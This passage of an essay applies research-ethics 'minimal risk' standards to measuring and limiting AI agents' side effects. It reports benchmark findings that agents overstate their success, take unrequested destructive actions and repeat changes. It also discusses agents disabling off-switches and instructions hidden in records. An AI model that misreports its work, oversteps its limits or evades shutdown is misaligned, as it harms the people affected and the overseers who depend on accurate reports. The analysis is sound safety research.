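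| Small | Common cold, one day | About 22,000 | Mild allergic reaction: 11–30 | Anxiety: 31,000 |
| Moderate | Fracture or dislocation, surfing contest | About 70 | Moderate allergic reaction: 2–5 | Bleeding that requires a transfusion: 160–733 |
| Significant | Torn knee ligament, sports practice | About 8 | Severe allergic reaction: 2–5 | Bleeding that requires surgery or a similar procedure: 67 |
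| Major | Loss of a finger, workday in a service job | About 0.008 | None listed | None listed |
| Severe | Paraplegia, day of skiing | About 0.03 | None listed | None listed |
| Catastrophic | Death, riskier car trip | About 0.2 | About 0, with one reported case | 0–40 |

(The estimate of 2–5 covers moderate and severe allergic reactions together.)

The skin test passes because its harms are no more likely than equally serious harms in everyday life. Brief pain is almost certain, but so is an everyday bruise, and the more serious reactions are less likely than equally serious sports injuries. This suggests that the 23% of chairs who called the test minimal risk were right, but Rid and colleagues estimated its harms for average adults, and the chairs were judging it for 11-year-olds.

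The liver biopsy fails at four levels. A patient is at least twice as likely to need a transfusion as a surfer is to break or dislocate a bone in a contest. Bleeding that requires surgery or a similar procedure is about eight times as likely as a torn ligament at sports practice. At the upper estimate, death is 200 times as likely as on the car trip. Rid and colleagues also say that a perforated colon is more likely than a comparable everyday harm, but their own estimate for it, 4 per 100,000, is half the estimate for the torn ligament. The biopsy would still fail without this comparison.

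The method also helps reviewers find the source of a disagreement. If they disagree about how bad a harm is, they can discuss what it does to a person's life, and if they disagree about how likely it is, they need better data. In the two examples, four doctors, a nurse and a philosopher independently placed the harms on the scale. They rarely disagreed, and when they did, it was typically by no more than one level.

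No board could do all this for every study. Rid and colleagues cite evidence that American boards may have as little as eight minutes to review a new study. They propose that regional or national committees assess the risks of common procedures and publish the results. Local boards would then only have to check whether anything about their own study or hospital changed those assessments. Boards would be more consistent because they would all start from the same estimates, even if those estimates were imperfect.

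### How the choice of activity can decide the result

Rid and colleagues chose sports, driving and work because these activities have the best data, and they presented their comparison as an illustration. Some sports, such as competitive surfing, are rarely part of an ordinary day. The method doesn't settle which activities are fair comparators, so a board has to decide that before using it.

The skin test's result is sensitive to this choice. At the upper estimate, the likelihood of a severe allergic reaction is 5 per 100,000, compared with 8 for a torn ligament at sports practice. If the board chose a gentler activity in which ligaments tear half as often, the limit would fall to 4 and the skin test could fail. According to California Healthline, Emanuel and Wendler themselves suggested a stricter standard that would leave out dangerous activities such as sports. That would remove three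 of the table's seven everyday figures.

The liver biopsy would fail under almost any reasonable choice of comparison activity. For it to pass at the "significant" level alone, the board would have to compare it with an activity about eight times as dangerous as sports practice. The method is therefore most reliable for procedures that few people would call minimal risk anyway, and less reliable for the borderline procedures where boards need the most help.

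Another problem is that the everyday figures come from different activities and age groups, so together they don't describe anyone's actual day. A procedure could pass even if it carried the fracture risk of a surfing contest, the paralysis risk of a day's skiing and the death risk of a car trip.

Combining them can also mean approving a more dangerous procedure and rejecting a safer one. Suppose one procedure has a 0.1 in 100,000 chance of killing the participant, and another has the same chance of making them lose a finger. The first passes because the everyday limit for death is 0.2 in 100,000, but the second fails because the limit for losing a finger is only 0.008.

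Comparing harms one at a time also makes the result depend on how finely someone divides them. If a procedure could cause 20 different "significant" injuries, each with a likelihood of 5 per 100,000, every injury would fall below the limit of 8 per 100,000, even though their combined likelihood would be about 100 per 100,000. Rid and colleagues check that the skin test doesn't cause more kinds of harm than daily life, but their four steps contain no rule for adding harms together.

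A board could fix both problems by counting all harms of a given level or worse. Let *S*ₖ be the chance that the procedure causes a harm at level *k* or above, and *D*ₖ the chance that one everyday activity does. The procedure passes if *S*ₖ ≤ *D*ₖ at every level. A small chance of losing a finger would no longer be less acceptable than the same chance of death, because the everyday limit for a lost finger would include deaths too. The 20 injuries would be counted together. Finding a single activity with good data for every level is difficult, since Rid and colleagues had to use five activities to fill part of their scale.

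*Is there an objective way to compare research risks?* (2012) raises philosophical objections to the four-step method and concludes that boards shouldn't use it alone or treat its result as final. It recommends that boards deliberate and use such methods to inform the discussion. That is sensible for borderline cases, although deliberation by itself could bring back the inconsistency the method was meant to reduce. A board that departs from the calculated result should at least say which harm, likelihood or activity it would change.

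### Rare harms are hard to rule out

The method also requires estimates of very small risks. Rid and colleagues usually classify evidence as strong if it comes from more than 1,000 observations. That is enough to estimate how often a skin test causes itching, but far too few to show that the test is as safe as a car trip.

A standard rule of thumb shows why. If nobody dies in *n* procedures, researchers can be 95% confident only that the risk of death is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 procedures without a death, the true risk could still be as high as 300 per 100,000, which is 1,500 times the everyday limit of 0.2 per 100,000. Researchers would need about 1.5 million procedures without a death to show the risk was below that limit.

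The same calculation supports the chairs who were cautious about the drug found safe in 500 adults. If "safe" meant that none of them died, the risk of death could still be as high as 600 per 100,000. Children might also react differently from adults. For a new drug or procedure, reviewers have to rely on other evidence, such as how it works and what effects similar ones have had. Rid and colleagues reasonably suggest that committees err on the side of caution when data are scarce, but this could mean that very few new procedures ever count as minimal risk.

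### Distress and embarrassment

Rid and colleagues' scale covers psychological conditions such as insomnia and depression, but they give no examples of social or economic harms because the severity of these depends too much on context. One person may lose a job because of an arrest record, while another is barely affected. This gap matters for social research and would matter even more for AI agents, which are more likely to leak a document than to physically injure someone.

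Boards often have to guess how upsetting a study will be. The National Research Council describes boards that obstructed surveys about sex or drugs, claiming without evidence that the questions might encourage people to try them. It also warns boards not to count hardship in people's lives as harm from a study, since a survey about discrimination doesn't necessarily add much to what participants already suffer.

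Two psychologists at the University of New Mexico had a dispute of this kind with their own board, which insisted that questions about rape and sex exceeded minimal risk. When they cited studies showing little harm, the board replied that New Mexico's students might be unusually vulnerable. They and two colleagues then tested that claim on those students in *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards* (Yeater, Miller and colleagues, 2012). They gave 504 undergraduates either questionnaires about trauma and sex or tests of vocabulary and reasoning. The students then compared the distress of taking part with that of everyday events.

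Students who answered the trauma and sex questions reported slightly more negative emotion than those who took the tests, but the averages were very low in both groups. The students who answered the questions also found the study less mentally tiring and saw more benefit in it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *'Sensitive'-Topics Research*, the researchers report that fewer than 4% of participants had negative emotions above the midpoint of the scale. On average, both groups rated each of 15 everyday events as more distressing than the study. Most students thought losing $20 or waiting 20 minutes at a bank would be worse than answering the trauma and sex questions.

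This is stronger evidence than a board's guess, and it depends less on the choice of comparison than the skin test's result does, because the study was less distressing than every daily-life event on the list. The trauma questions caused a little more negative emotion than the routine psychological tests, which are the other standard in the legal definition. But the definition joins the two standards with "or", so the comparison with daily life is enough.

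There are still reasons for caution. The researchers had an interest in the result, because the board had been delaying their work. The students compared a study they had just finished with events they only imagined, and people may exaggerate how upset they would be about losing a $20 bill. All the participants were students at one university, so older people or patients in treatment might react differently.

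The psychologist Evan Harrington has developed a questionnaire that would let researchers collect such comparisons routinely. According to Relias Media's *How do IRBs or PIs Rate the Risk of Ordinary Life Experiences?*, participants rate their distress about 15 everyday experiences from 1 to 11, then rate the study on the same scale. The experiences range from hearing a mosquito buzz in one's ear to getting lost in a frightening neighbourhood. Many studies might look harmful compared with the mosquito, but almost any would look harmless compared with getting lost, so Harrington uses a routine blood draw as the benchmark.

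People's fear of needles varies too, so it matters whose rating sets the limit. If researchers used each participant's own rating, the standard would be relative to the individual, and someone terrified of needles would have a higher limit than everyone else. Using the average rating in the general population would avoid this.

### Leaked answers

Ratings of distress cover only what it is like to take part, so they leave out what happens if somebody else sees the answers. The National Research Council attributes most of the social, economic and legal harms of social research to such leaks. For example, a woman who joins a study of domestic violence may be in danger if her partner finds out. A student who admits in a confidential survey to cheating could suffer if the university learned about it.

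The risk of this kind of harm is the chance of a leak multiplied by the chance that the leak causes the harm. If a hypothetical study has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking someone's answers, and one leak in ten would lead to that person losing a job, the risk of losing the job is 1 in 10,000. Encryption that made a leak ten times less likely would reduce the risk to 1 in 100,000, even though losing a job would be just as bad. This is why the National Research Council wants boards to judge a study with its protections in place.

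To complete the comparison, a board would need to know how often people lose their jobs because of leaks in everyday life. Researchers have far better figures for fractures than for job losses of this kind. The National Research Council calls for research into how common and how serious everyday harms are, which would help boards assess the risk of leaks as well as distress.

Better data would not settle every disagreement, because boards also differ about which event creates the risk. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* describes a panel of board experts who commented anonymously on research that links existing records about people. One participant wrote that conservative institutions might place a study above minimal risk because it used sensitive, identifiable records, while others would consider only the data collection and call the same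 study minimal risk.

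## How to measure the side effects of an AI system

A developer who wants to limit side effects first needs a way to measure them. Ethics boards start from a list of known harms, such as bleeding or a leaked survey answer. Nobody can list everything a capable AI system might break, so many AI researchers have looked instead for a single impact measure that covers any change to the world.

A small example, adapted from Krakovna and colleagues, shows how three of these measures work. A robot has to get from the top left of this grid to the top right.

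| Robot | Vase | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | empty |

The straight route takes two moves and breaks the vase. The detour along the bottom row takes four moves and leaves it whole.

### Comparing billions of facts

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worried about powerful AI systems with simple goals. A system told to filter spam, for example, could succeed by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving such a system the objective

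*U* = *u* − μ*R*

where *u* is its success at the task, *R* is its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper bound on *u* but none on *R*, so that the system can't make up for enormous damage with enormous success.

To calculate *R*, the system compares the world in which someone switches it on (*X*) with the world in which nobody does (¬*X*). It describes each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one possible combination of these facts, then

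*R* = the largest value, over all *V*, of |P(*V* given *X*) − P(*V* given ¬*X*)|

A system could hardly take over the world without changing some of the facts used to measure its side effects. Designers have to exclude any facts that change just because the system is running, such as its own electricity use.

Suppose the only fact we consider in the grid is whether the vase is broken by evening, and a cat has a 2% chance of breaking it anyway. If the robot takes the straight route, the chance that the vase is broken rises to 100%, so *R* is 0.98. If it takes the detour, the chance stays at 2% and *R* is zero.

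With many facts, this formula can miss large changes. Suppose there are 20 independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false. Each combination of all 20 has a probability of about one in a million. If an AI system forces one fact to be true, half the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible, but no single probability changes by more than about one in a million. *R* is therefore almost zero, although the system has determined one of the facts. Adding up the sizes of all the changes and halving the total would give 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein say "softer" versions of the formula could work, and a real system would need one.

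The choice of facts to measure matters too, so designers have to decide which changes people care about. Naiff and Goel describe an AI system that predicts its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and, within a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact means the amount of mass moved, killing every human would count as trivial by comparison.

### Counting the situations that remain within reach

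Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how many situations, or states, an agent puts out of reach. Let reach(*x*, *y*) be a number from 0 to 1 that shows how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. In the general version, reach(*x*, *y*) is the expected value of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps needed and γ is a discount that makes slow routes count for less. With γ = 1, it is the chance of ever reaching *y* from *x*.

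If *b* is the baseline state, *c* is the current state and *n* is the number of possible states, the *relative reachability* score is

(1/*n*) × the sum, over every state *s*, of max(reach(*b*, *s*) − reach(*c*, *s*), 0)

The grid has 11 states. If the vase is whole, the robot can be on any of the five squares it doesn't occupy, and if the vase is broken, the robot can be on any of the six. The robot can reach all 11 states at the start but only six after breaking the vase. With γ = 1, the straight route scores 5/11, or about 0.45, and the detour scores zero.

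A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It gives the maximum score for any irreversible change, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a game where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent could take a longer route and leave the box where it could still be moved, or take a shorter route and jam the box permanently in a corner. Either way, the agent could not return exactly to the starting state, so the simpler measure penalised both routes equally and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one.

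Even this score isn't proportional to damage. If there are ten vases and we ignore the robot's position, there are 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase rules out half of them, breaking a second rules out another quarter, and breaking the tenth rules out only 1/1,024. The last vase adds 1/512 as much to the score as the first, although the owner may value them all equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. They also acknowledge that nobody can calculate the exact score for anything much more complex than these grids, because the calculation requires comparing every pair of states.

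### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Damage to a factory's equipment interferes with almost anything someone might want to make there. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used this idea to define *attainable utility preservation*. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue but has to remain able to pursue. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent could do at that goal if it took action *a* now and then did its best to achieve the goal. *Q*ᵢ(∅) is how well it could do if it did nothing now. The impact of the action is

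(sum of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(∅)|) / (sum of *Q*ᵢ(∅))

The agent multiplies this score by a penalty weight and subtracts the result from its reward for the task.

Suppose the extra goals in the grid are a whole vase and a broken vase, each worth 1 if the robot can still achieve it and 0 if it can't. Stepping onto the vase breaks it, so the robot can still achieve a broken vase but not a whole one. The total change is 1 and the total for doing nothing is 2, so the score is 1/2, or 0.5.

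The designer can generate goals at random instead of guessing which ones matter. Turner and colleagues usually generated 30 at a time, and found that as few as five could be enough to prevent a side effect in a simple game.

The score counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can do better at almost any goal than if someone had turned it off, so this scores as a large impact. A measure that counted only losses would not detect this. But counting gains also means an agent can get a high score without harming anybody, for instance by making an improvement that people want.

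### Grid worlds and SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested their method, attainable utility preservation, in five small games, which involved a crate that could get stuck, a person in the way, an off-switch, a vase on a conveyor belt and a pallet that the agent was supposed to leave alone. An ordinary learning agent behaved well in two of the games, an agent using relative reachability in three, and an agent using attainable utility preservation in all five. Relative reachability failed because of the choice of baseline and because it counted only losses, so the results don't show that it is a worse idea. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every game if they changed both. Attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch game when the agent had to learn without a model for predicting delayed effects.

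Each game had only dozens of states and one planned side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. It neither gains nor loses points for disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby. Afterwards, the test compares where the green cells are with where they would have been without the agent. The side-effect score is roughly how much movement it would take to turn one arrangement into the other. Ordinary agents did their tasks well but caused large side effects.

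In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with a single extra goal generated by a neural network. The table compares their agent with an ordinary one.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
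| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | 11% higher |

These results are mixed but encouraging, since the agent often caused less damage without doing worse at its task. A simpler penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more side effects in some of the unchanging worlds. But in the world where new cells kept appearing, agents with that penalty usually earned nothing. The researchers tested all these agents on the levels used in training, so the results don't show how the agents would do on unfamiliar ones.

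Other researchers also used SafeLife, including in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), which covered both still and changing worlds. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaced the extra goals with scores from several overseers and adjusted the penalty weight until the observed rate of bad outcomes met a chosen target.

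### Why only foreseeable effects can count

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. The election is so close that this vote makes Alice the winner. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should still count as low impact, because all sorts of trivial things could have decided an election that close.

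The formula gives this result because it compares probabilities before the event. If Alice's chance of winning the election was 50% with either breakfast, the choice of breakfast had no measured impact. If the system had known that apricots would raise her chance to 90%, the difference would be 40 percentage points, and serving them would look like election interference.

Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger can eventually delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different child is born. Nobody can limit such effects, because nobody can tell which actions will make them better or worse.

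If a rule counts only the harms an agent predicts, developers could lower the agent's measured impact by withholding information from it. In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the system estimates its own impact, so a system with little information about its surroundings will predict few harms. The limit should instead depend on what a careful developer could have predicted after reasonable testing.

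The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill use similar facts to raise a problem for ordinary morality in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021). Many people believe that the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equally large benefit. But a drive to the shops slightly changes the traffic, which over many years changes who is born and who dies in accidents. The drive will probably cause many deaths and prevent about as many. If the deaths it causes count for more than the deaths it prevents, the drive is wrong, and so is almost everything else people do, so they should do as little as possible.

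One reply is that the rule against harming people should protect each person's prospects. As far as anyone can tell beforehand, the drive is about as likely to save any particular person from a distant accident as to cause one, so those remote effects don't raise anybody's risk. When a factory releases a cancer-causing chemical, nobody knows who will die, but the release raises the risk for everyone nearby. Understood this way, the rule forbids the pollution but doesn't count the drive's remote effects against it, only its ordinary risk of hitting someone.

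A drawback of the reply about individual prospects is that it allows people to do things they know will eventually kill somebody, as long as they can't tell whom and nobody's prospects get worse. Mogensen and MacAskill instead favour accepting a demanding duty to benefit people in the distant future. But the reply is a better fit for a limit on AI side effects, because the legal definition of minimal risk already counts only "anticipated" harm. The reply also supports comparing probabilities separately for each person.

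### Why everyday figures don't fit these scores

The same broken vase scored 0.98, about 0.45 and 0.5 on the three measures. The 0.98 is a difference in probability, and it would be the same however much the vase was worth. The other two scores aren't probabilities of any event.

An everyday risk, by contrast, is a rate for a particular kind of harm, such as eight torn knee ligaments per 100,000 sports practices. We can't meaningfully compare an impact score of 0.45 with that rate. We can't compare the 39% in the SafeLife results with it either, because that figure compares amounts of disturbance to green cells, and this disturbance doesn't affect any person.

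The scores can also change when the harm stays the same. Suppose the designer of the vase robot adds eight goals that are fully achievable whether or not the vase breaks. The total for doing nothing rises from 2 to 10, so the score for breaking the vase falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A fixed limit of 0.2 would then allow the robot to break it.

A developer could try to convert impact scores into risks by running an agent many times and recording how often each level of impact leads to each kind of harm. The conversion would be reliable only for work similar to the tests, and it would require a list of harms. That list would then determine the limit, but the impact score could still help detect damage that nobody had thought to include.

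### How often agents do the task and cause harm

Tests of language-model agents mostly look for specific harms. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer. As Chen and colleagues describe the method, it repeatedly rewords a harmless request until an agent does something harmful. A language model then judges from the agent's actions whether harm occurred. The method shows that harmless requests can lead to harm, but it counts harm whether or not the agent completed the task.

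Chen and colleagues adapted this approach for VeriHarm-Bench, their benchmark of harmful success. They started with 200 ordinary scripting jobs and used two kinds of rewording from Jones and colleagues. One makes the instructions less specific, and the other gives the agent more freedom in how it handles problems. After a single rewording, agents succeeded and did harm in 16% or 21% of attempts, depending on which model did the rewording. Within five tries, the figures rose to 64% and 71%, so a few small changes to an ordinary request were often enough to produce harmful results.

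The four agents had harmful successes on 58% of tasks overall, or about 61% of the tasks they completed. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks, 98.7%, but also had the highest rate of harmful success, 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest, 51%. A developer who chose among the four by completion rate alone would have picked the one with the most harmful successes.

These tests check only the computer's final state. If an agent makes a private folder public and then private again an hour later, the tests don't detect the change, even if a stranger copied the contents in the meantime.

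*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports results from another benchmark, ClawsBench, whose tasks are more like office work. Agents using simulated email, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. That range is much lower than the figure for VeriHarm-Bench, whose tasks were chosen to produce harm.

Workplaces are also messier than most tests. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added four everyday hazards to simulated tasks:

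- a message from somebody else who wants to change the user's instructions;
- an instruction hidden in a record;
- a suggestion to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve;
- an error message that doesn't say whether an action went through.

With all four present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. The share of runs in which agents claimed more success than they had achieved rose from 27.4% to 61.4%, so a developer can't measure side effects by asking the agent what it did.

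### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

A developer can check for more than one chosen harm per task by classifying the actions themselves. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this in *CAREFUL-BENCH* for the 128 functions in a widely used test of how well models operate software. They ran each function in a simulator and compared its state before and after. Seventy-nine functions only read information, and 49 changed something.

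Kovalenko and Redchych called a change *destructive* if it couldn't be undone or if it reached other people. A program can't fully determine this, so two humans and two language models classified the functions independently. The four agreed fairly well but disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether overwriting a file counts as deleting data. To be cautious, Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any of the four classified it that way, which gave 24 destructive functions.

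They then rescored 11 openly available models. The standard test checks only the final state, so unnecessary actions along the way don't affect the score. When destructive actions that nobody had requested counted as failures, the leading model's score fell by 14.5 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed, so the old ranking was still a good guide to which model was better, but it didn't show how much unnecessary damage even the best one did.

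The standard test also penalizes caution. Its simulated user never answers questions, so a model that asks permission before deleting something fails that step. Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who replies. Even then, out of 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six while getting confirmation for every such action. Telling models which functions were destructive made no measurable difference for any of the eight tested that way.

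This classification is closer to a measure of harm than an impact score is, because it identifies actions that delete data, make payments or send messages to other people. But sending a friend a birthday greeting and sending a stranger someone's medical history both count as destructive, so the developer still has to judge how bad each result would be and estimate how likely it is.

### An agent moves a clinic's appointments

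Suppose a clinic wants an agent to move 10,000 appointments from an old booking system to a new one. Without the agent, staff would do the job by hand, so their error rate is a fair comparison.

The clinic can begin by sorting the agent's actions into the four categories that Kovalenko and Redchych use in their study of small agents: calculating, reading information, making changes that someone can correct later, and making irreversible changes. Reading the old bookings is low-risk unless the information goes somewhere it shouldn't. Someone can correct a wrongly entered appointment, but a reminder can't be taken back once the patient has read it. Deleting the old bookings is also irreversible unless the clinic has a backup.

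An agent can also cause problems by repeating an action. If the new system fails without showing whether it saved a booking, an agent that tries again may create a duplicate. According to Kovalenko and Redchych, Li (2026) found that leading agents repeated a change in 56% to 74% of cases where the outcome was still pending or the same request had arrived twice.

Next, the clinic lists the possible harms to patients and grades each one on Rid and colleagues' scale. The invented figures below show the number of patients harmed per 10,000 appointments moved. For simplicity, no patient suffers more than one harm.

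| Harm | Grade | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing duplicate reminder | Negligible | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong appointment time, so the patient has to come back | Small | 12 | 30 |
| Reminder reveals the appointment to somebody else | Moderate | 3 | 2 |
| Lost "urgent" label delays treatment and causes lasting injury | Major | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how the clinic might reach such an estimate. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 appointments are urgent and the agent loses the label on one in 200 of them, or two in total. If one lost label in ten leads to lasting injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.2. Staff lose the label on one urgent appointment in 80, or five in total, so their expected number of injuries is 0.5.

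The clinic then counts all harms of a given grade or worse:

| Grade or worse | Agent | Staff | Agent no worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 55.2 | 92.5 | Yes |
| Small | 15.2 | 32.5 | Yes |
| Moderate | 3.2 | 2.5 | No |
| Major | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |

The agent causes 40% fewer harms in total but fails at the moderate level because it reveals more appointments to other people. The clinic could fix this by having a staff member check the contact details before any reminders go out. If this reduced the leaks from three to one, the moderate figure would fall to 1.2 and the agent would pass.

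The result also depends on how the clinic grades a leak. If it called a leak a small harm, the original agent would pass at every level. That grade might be reasonable for a dental check-up but not for a fertility clinic or a patient with a violent partner. The clinic would have to make this judgement itself, preferably with advice from patients.

The clinic could replace the invented numbers with measurements by running the agent on a copy of its records with the reminders switched off. Serious injuries are too rare to be a practical way to compare the agent with staff, so the clinic could count lost labels, which are much more common. If the agent moved 240 urgent test appointments without losing a label, the clinic could be 95% confident that the agent's error rate was below the staff's rate of one in 80. The clinic would still need other evidence about how often a lost label leads to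 an injury.

Testers find serious problems sooner if they run risky cases more often. Maji and Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, graded 70 airline-booking scenarios by how bad a failure would be, from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. They used these grades and earlier failures to choose which scenarios to run again. With 50 runs, this method found 86% of the failures it could possibly have found, weighted by seriousness, compared with 25% when they divided the runs evenly. But a sample chosen to contain many failures exaggerates how often they happen. The clinic should use one set of tests to find problems and a separate random sample of its appointments to estimate their rates.

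Average rates can also hide a mistake that affects everyone at once. Suppose the agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of misreading a clock setting and moving all 10,000 appointments by an hour. On average, this adds only ten wrong times per 10,000 appointments, which brings the agent's total to 22, still below the staff's 30. But if the mistake happens, every patient could come at the wrong time, whereas the staff's errors would be scattered among correct bookings. The clinic can reduce this risk by having the agent move 100 appointments at a time and checking a few from each batch before the agent continues.

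## How to set the limit so that the system still does useful work

An agent that does nothing causes no side effects, so a limit is useful only if the agent can stay below it and still do its job. Armstrong and Levinstein's objective, *U* = *u* − μ*R*, subtracts a penalty for impact (*R*) from success at the task (*u*, from 0 to 1 in the examples below). If the penalty weight μ is 0.1, ten units of impact cancel out complete success. The agent picks the plan with the highest *U*, and doing nothing scores zero.

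Lindner and colleagues point out that the penalty weight, μ, also has to convert units. If designers measured a factory's waste in grams instead of kilograms, *R* would be 1,000 times larger, and μ would have to be 1,000 times smaller to produce the same behaviour. A value of μ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the units of *R*.

With a hard cap, the designers instead choose a limit *L*, and the agent picks the most successful plan with *R* ≤ *L*.

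### Lowering the penalty until the agent acts

Designers rarely know the right value of μ in advance. According to Lindner and colleagues, designers often start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does what they want. They hope the first plan the agent finds worthwhile will have only minor side effects.

Suppose an office asks an agent to get rid of spam. The agent can adjust the spam filter, which removes most of the spam and disturbs little else (*u* = 0.9, *R* = 2). Or it can block all email from outside the office, which removes all the spam but also the clients' messages (*u* = 1, *R* = 50). The table shows *U* for each plan.

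| μ | Adjust the filter | Block outside email | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | −49 | Do nothing |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | −4 | Adjust the filter |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.5 | Adjust the filter |
| 0.001 | 0.898 | 0.95 | Block outside email |

Adjusting the filter beats doing nothing if 0.9 − 2μ > 0, so μ must be below 0.45. It beats blocking outside email if 0.9 − 2μ > 1 − 50μ, so μ must also be above about 0.002. The top of this range is more than 200 times the bottom, so designers who divide μ by ten at each step will try a value within it.

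They could still miss it by subtracting a fixed amount each time. In steps of 0.5, they would try 1, 0.5 and 0. The agent would do nothing at the first two values and block all outside email at the third. Lindner and colleagues warn that fixed steps can jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

### When no penalty weight works

Suppose the designers use a cruder measure that counts every blocked message equally. Nearly all the blocked messages are junk under either plan, so adjusting the filter scores 20 and blocking outside email scores 21.

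| μ | Adjust the filter | Block outside email | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 | Do nothing |
| 0.047 | −0.04 | 0.013 | Block outside email |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.16 | Block outside email |

Adjusting the filter now beats doing nothing only if μ is below 0.045, and it beats blocking outside email only if μ is above 0.1, so no value of μ makes it the best choice. As the designers lower μ, however small the steps, the agent does nothing until μ reaches about 0.048 and then blocks all outside email.

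The agent skips the filter because the last bit of success adds so little impact. Adjusting the filter gains 0.9 for 20 units of impact, or 0.045 per unit. Switching to the total block gains another 0.1 for only one more unit. Any penalty low enough to make the filter worthwhile therefore also makes switching to the block worthwhile.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned that designers might lower μ a million times without result, and that the next reduction might take the agent straight past the safe range. Naiff and Goel add that the designers may not notice, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. An office would soon notice that its clients had stopped getting in touch, but an agent that got its work done by weakening a security setting might look successful for months.

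A wider choice of plans doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a setting *x* that can take any value from 0 to 90 degrees. The designer wants to minimise cos *x* while keeping sin *x* no higher than 0.5, so the best setting is 30 degrees. If the designer replaces the limit with a weighted penalty on sin *x*, any weight below 1 leads to 90 degrees, where sin *x* is twice the limit. Any weight above 1 leads to 0 degrees, where cos *x* is at its highest. No weight leads to 30 degrees or any other setting in between.

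Sensitive surroundings can cause the same problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that if almost any action changes a great many things, an agent will do nothing unless μ is very small, and then the penalty may not prevent serious harm. Suppose every action in the original spam example adds 440 units of harmless disturbance, so that the two plans score 442 and 490. Adjusting the filter now beats doing nothing only if μ is below 0.00204, and beats the block only if μ is above 0.00208. No value of μ meets both conditions, so the agent never adjusts the filter, even though the two plans still differ by 48 units.

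### What a hard cap changes

A cap can select the filter in all of these cases. With scores of 2 and 50, any cap from 2 to just under 50 works. With scores of 442 and 490, any cap from 442 to just under 490 works. The range is equally wide because disturbance common to both plans shifts it without narrowing it. With scores of 20 and 21, the cap has to be at least 20 and less than 21.

Designers could easily miss that last range if they raised the cap three units at a time, going from 18, where the agent does nothing, to 21, where it blocks all outside email. A cap makes it possible to select the filter, but designers still need to know where to set the cap.

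A penalty implies a rough cap on impact. Since *u* can't exceed 1, no plan with an impact above 1/μ can beat doing nothing. But for the filter to be worthwhile at 20 units, μ must be below 0.045, which puts the cap above 22 and lets the block through as well.

Caps also work with a less precise impact measure. Naiff and Goel note that when designers care only whether impact stays below some tolerance, the exact score of a very damaging plan hardly matters as long as it is above that tolerance. The measure still has to count the right things. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that can release either a little poison or a lot of harmless oxygen. A cap on kilograms of waste would favour the poison, just as a penalty does.

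The main weakness of a cap is that it gives the agent no reason to reduce impact below it. If the cap were 49, the agent would choose a plan with *u* = 0.91 and *R* = 49 over adjusting the filter, accepting 47 more units of impact for a tiny gain. Designers can avoid this by combining a cap with a small penalty on impact. Ethics boards do something similar when they apply a risk threshold and also require researchers to minimise risks below it.

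Enforcing a cap during training takes some work, since designers can't inspect every plan in advance. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate a method that adjusts the penalty weight automatically:

new μ = max(0, μ + η(*R* − *L*))

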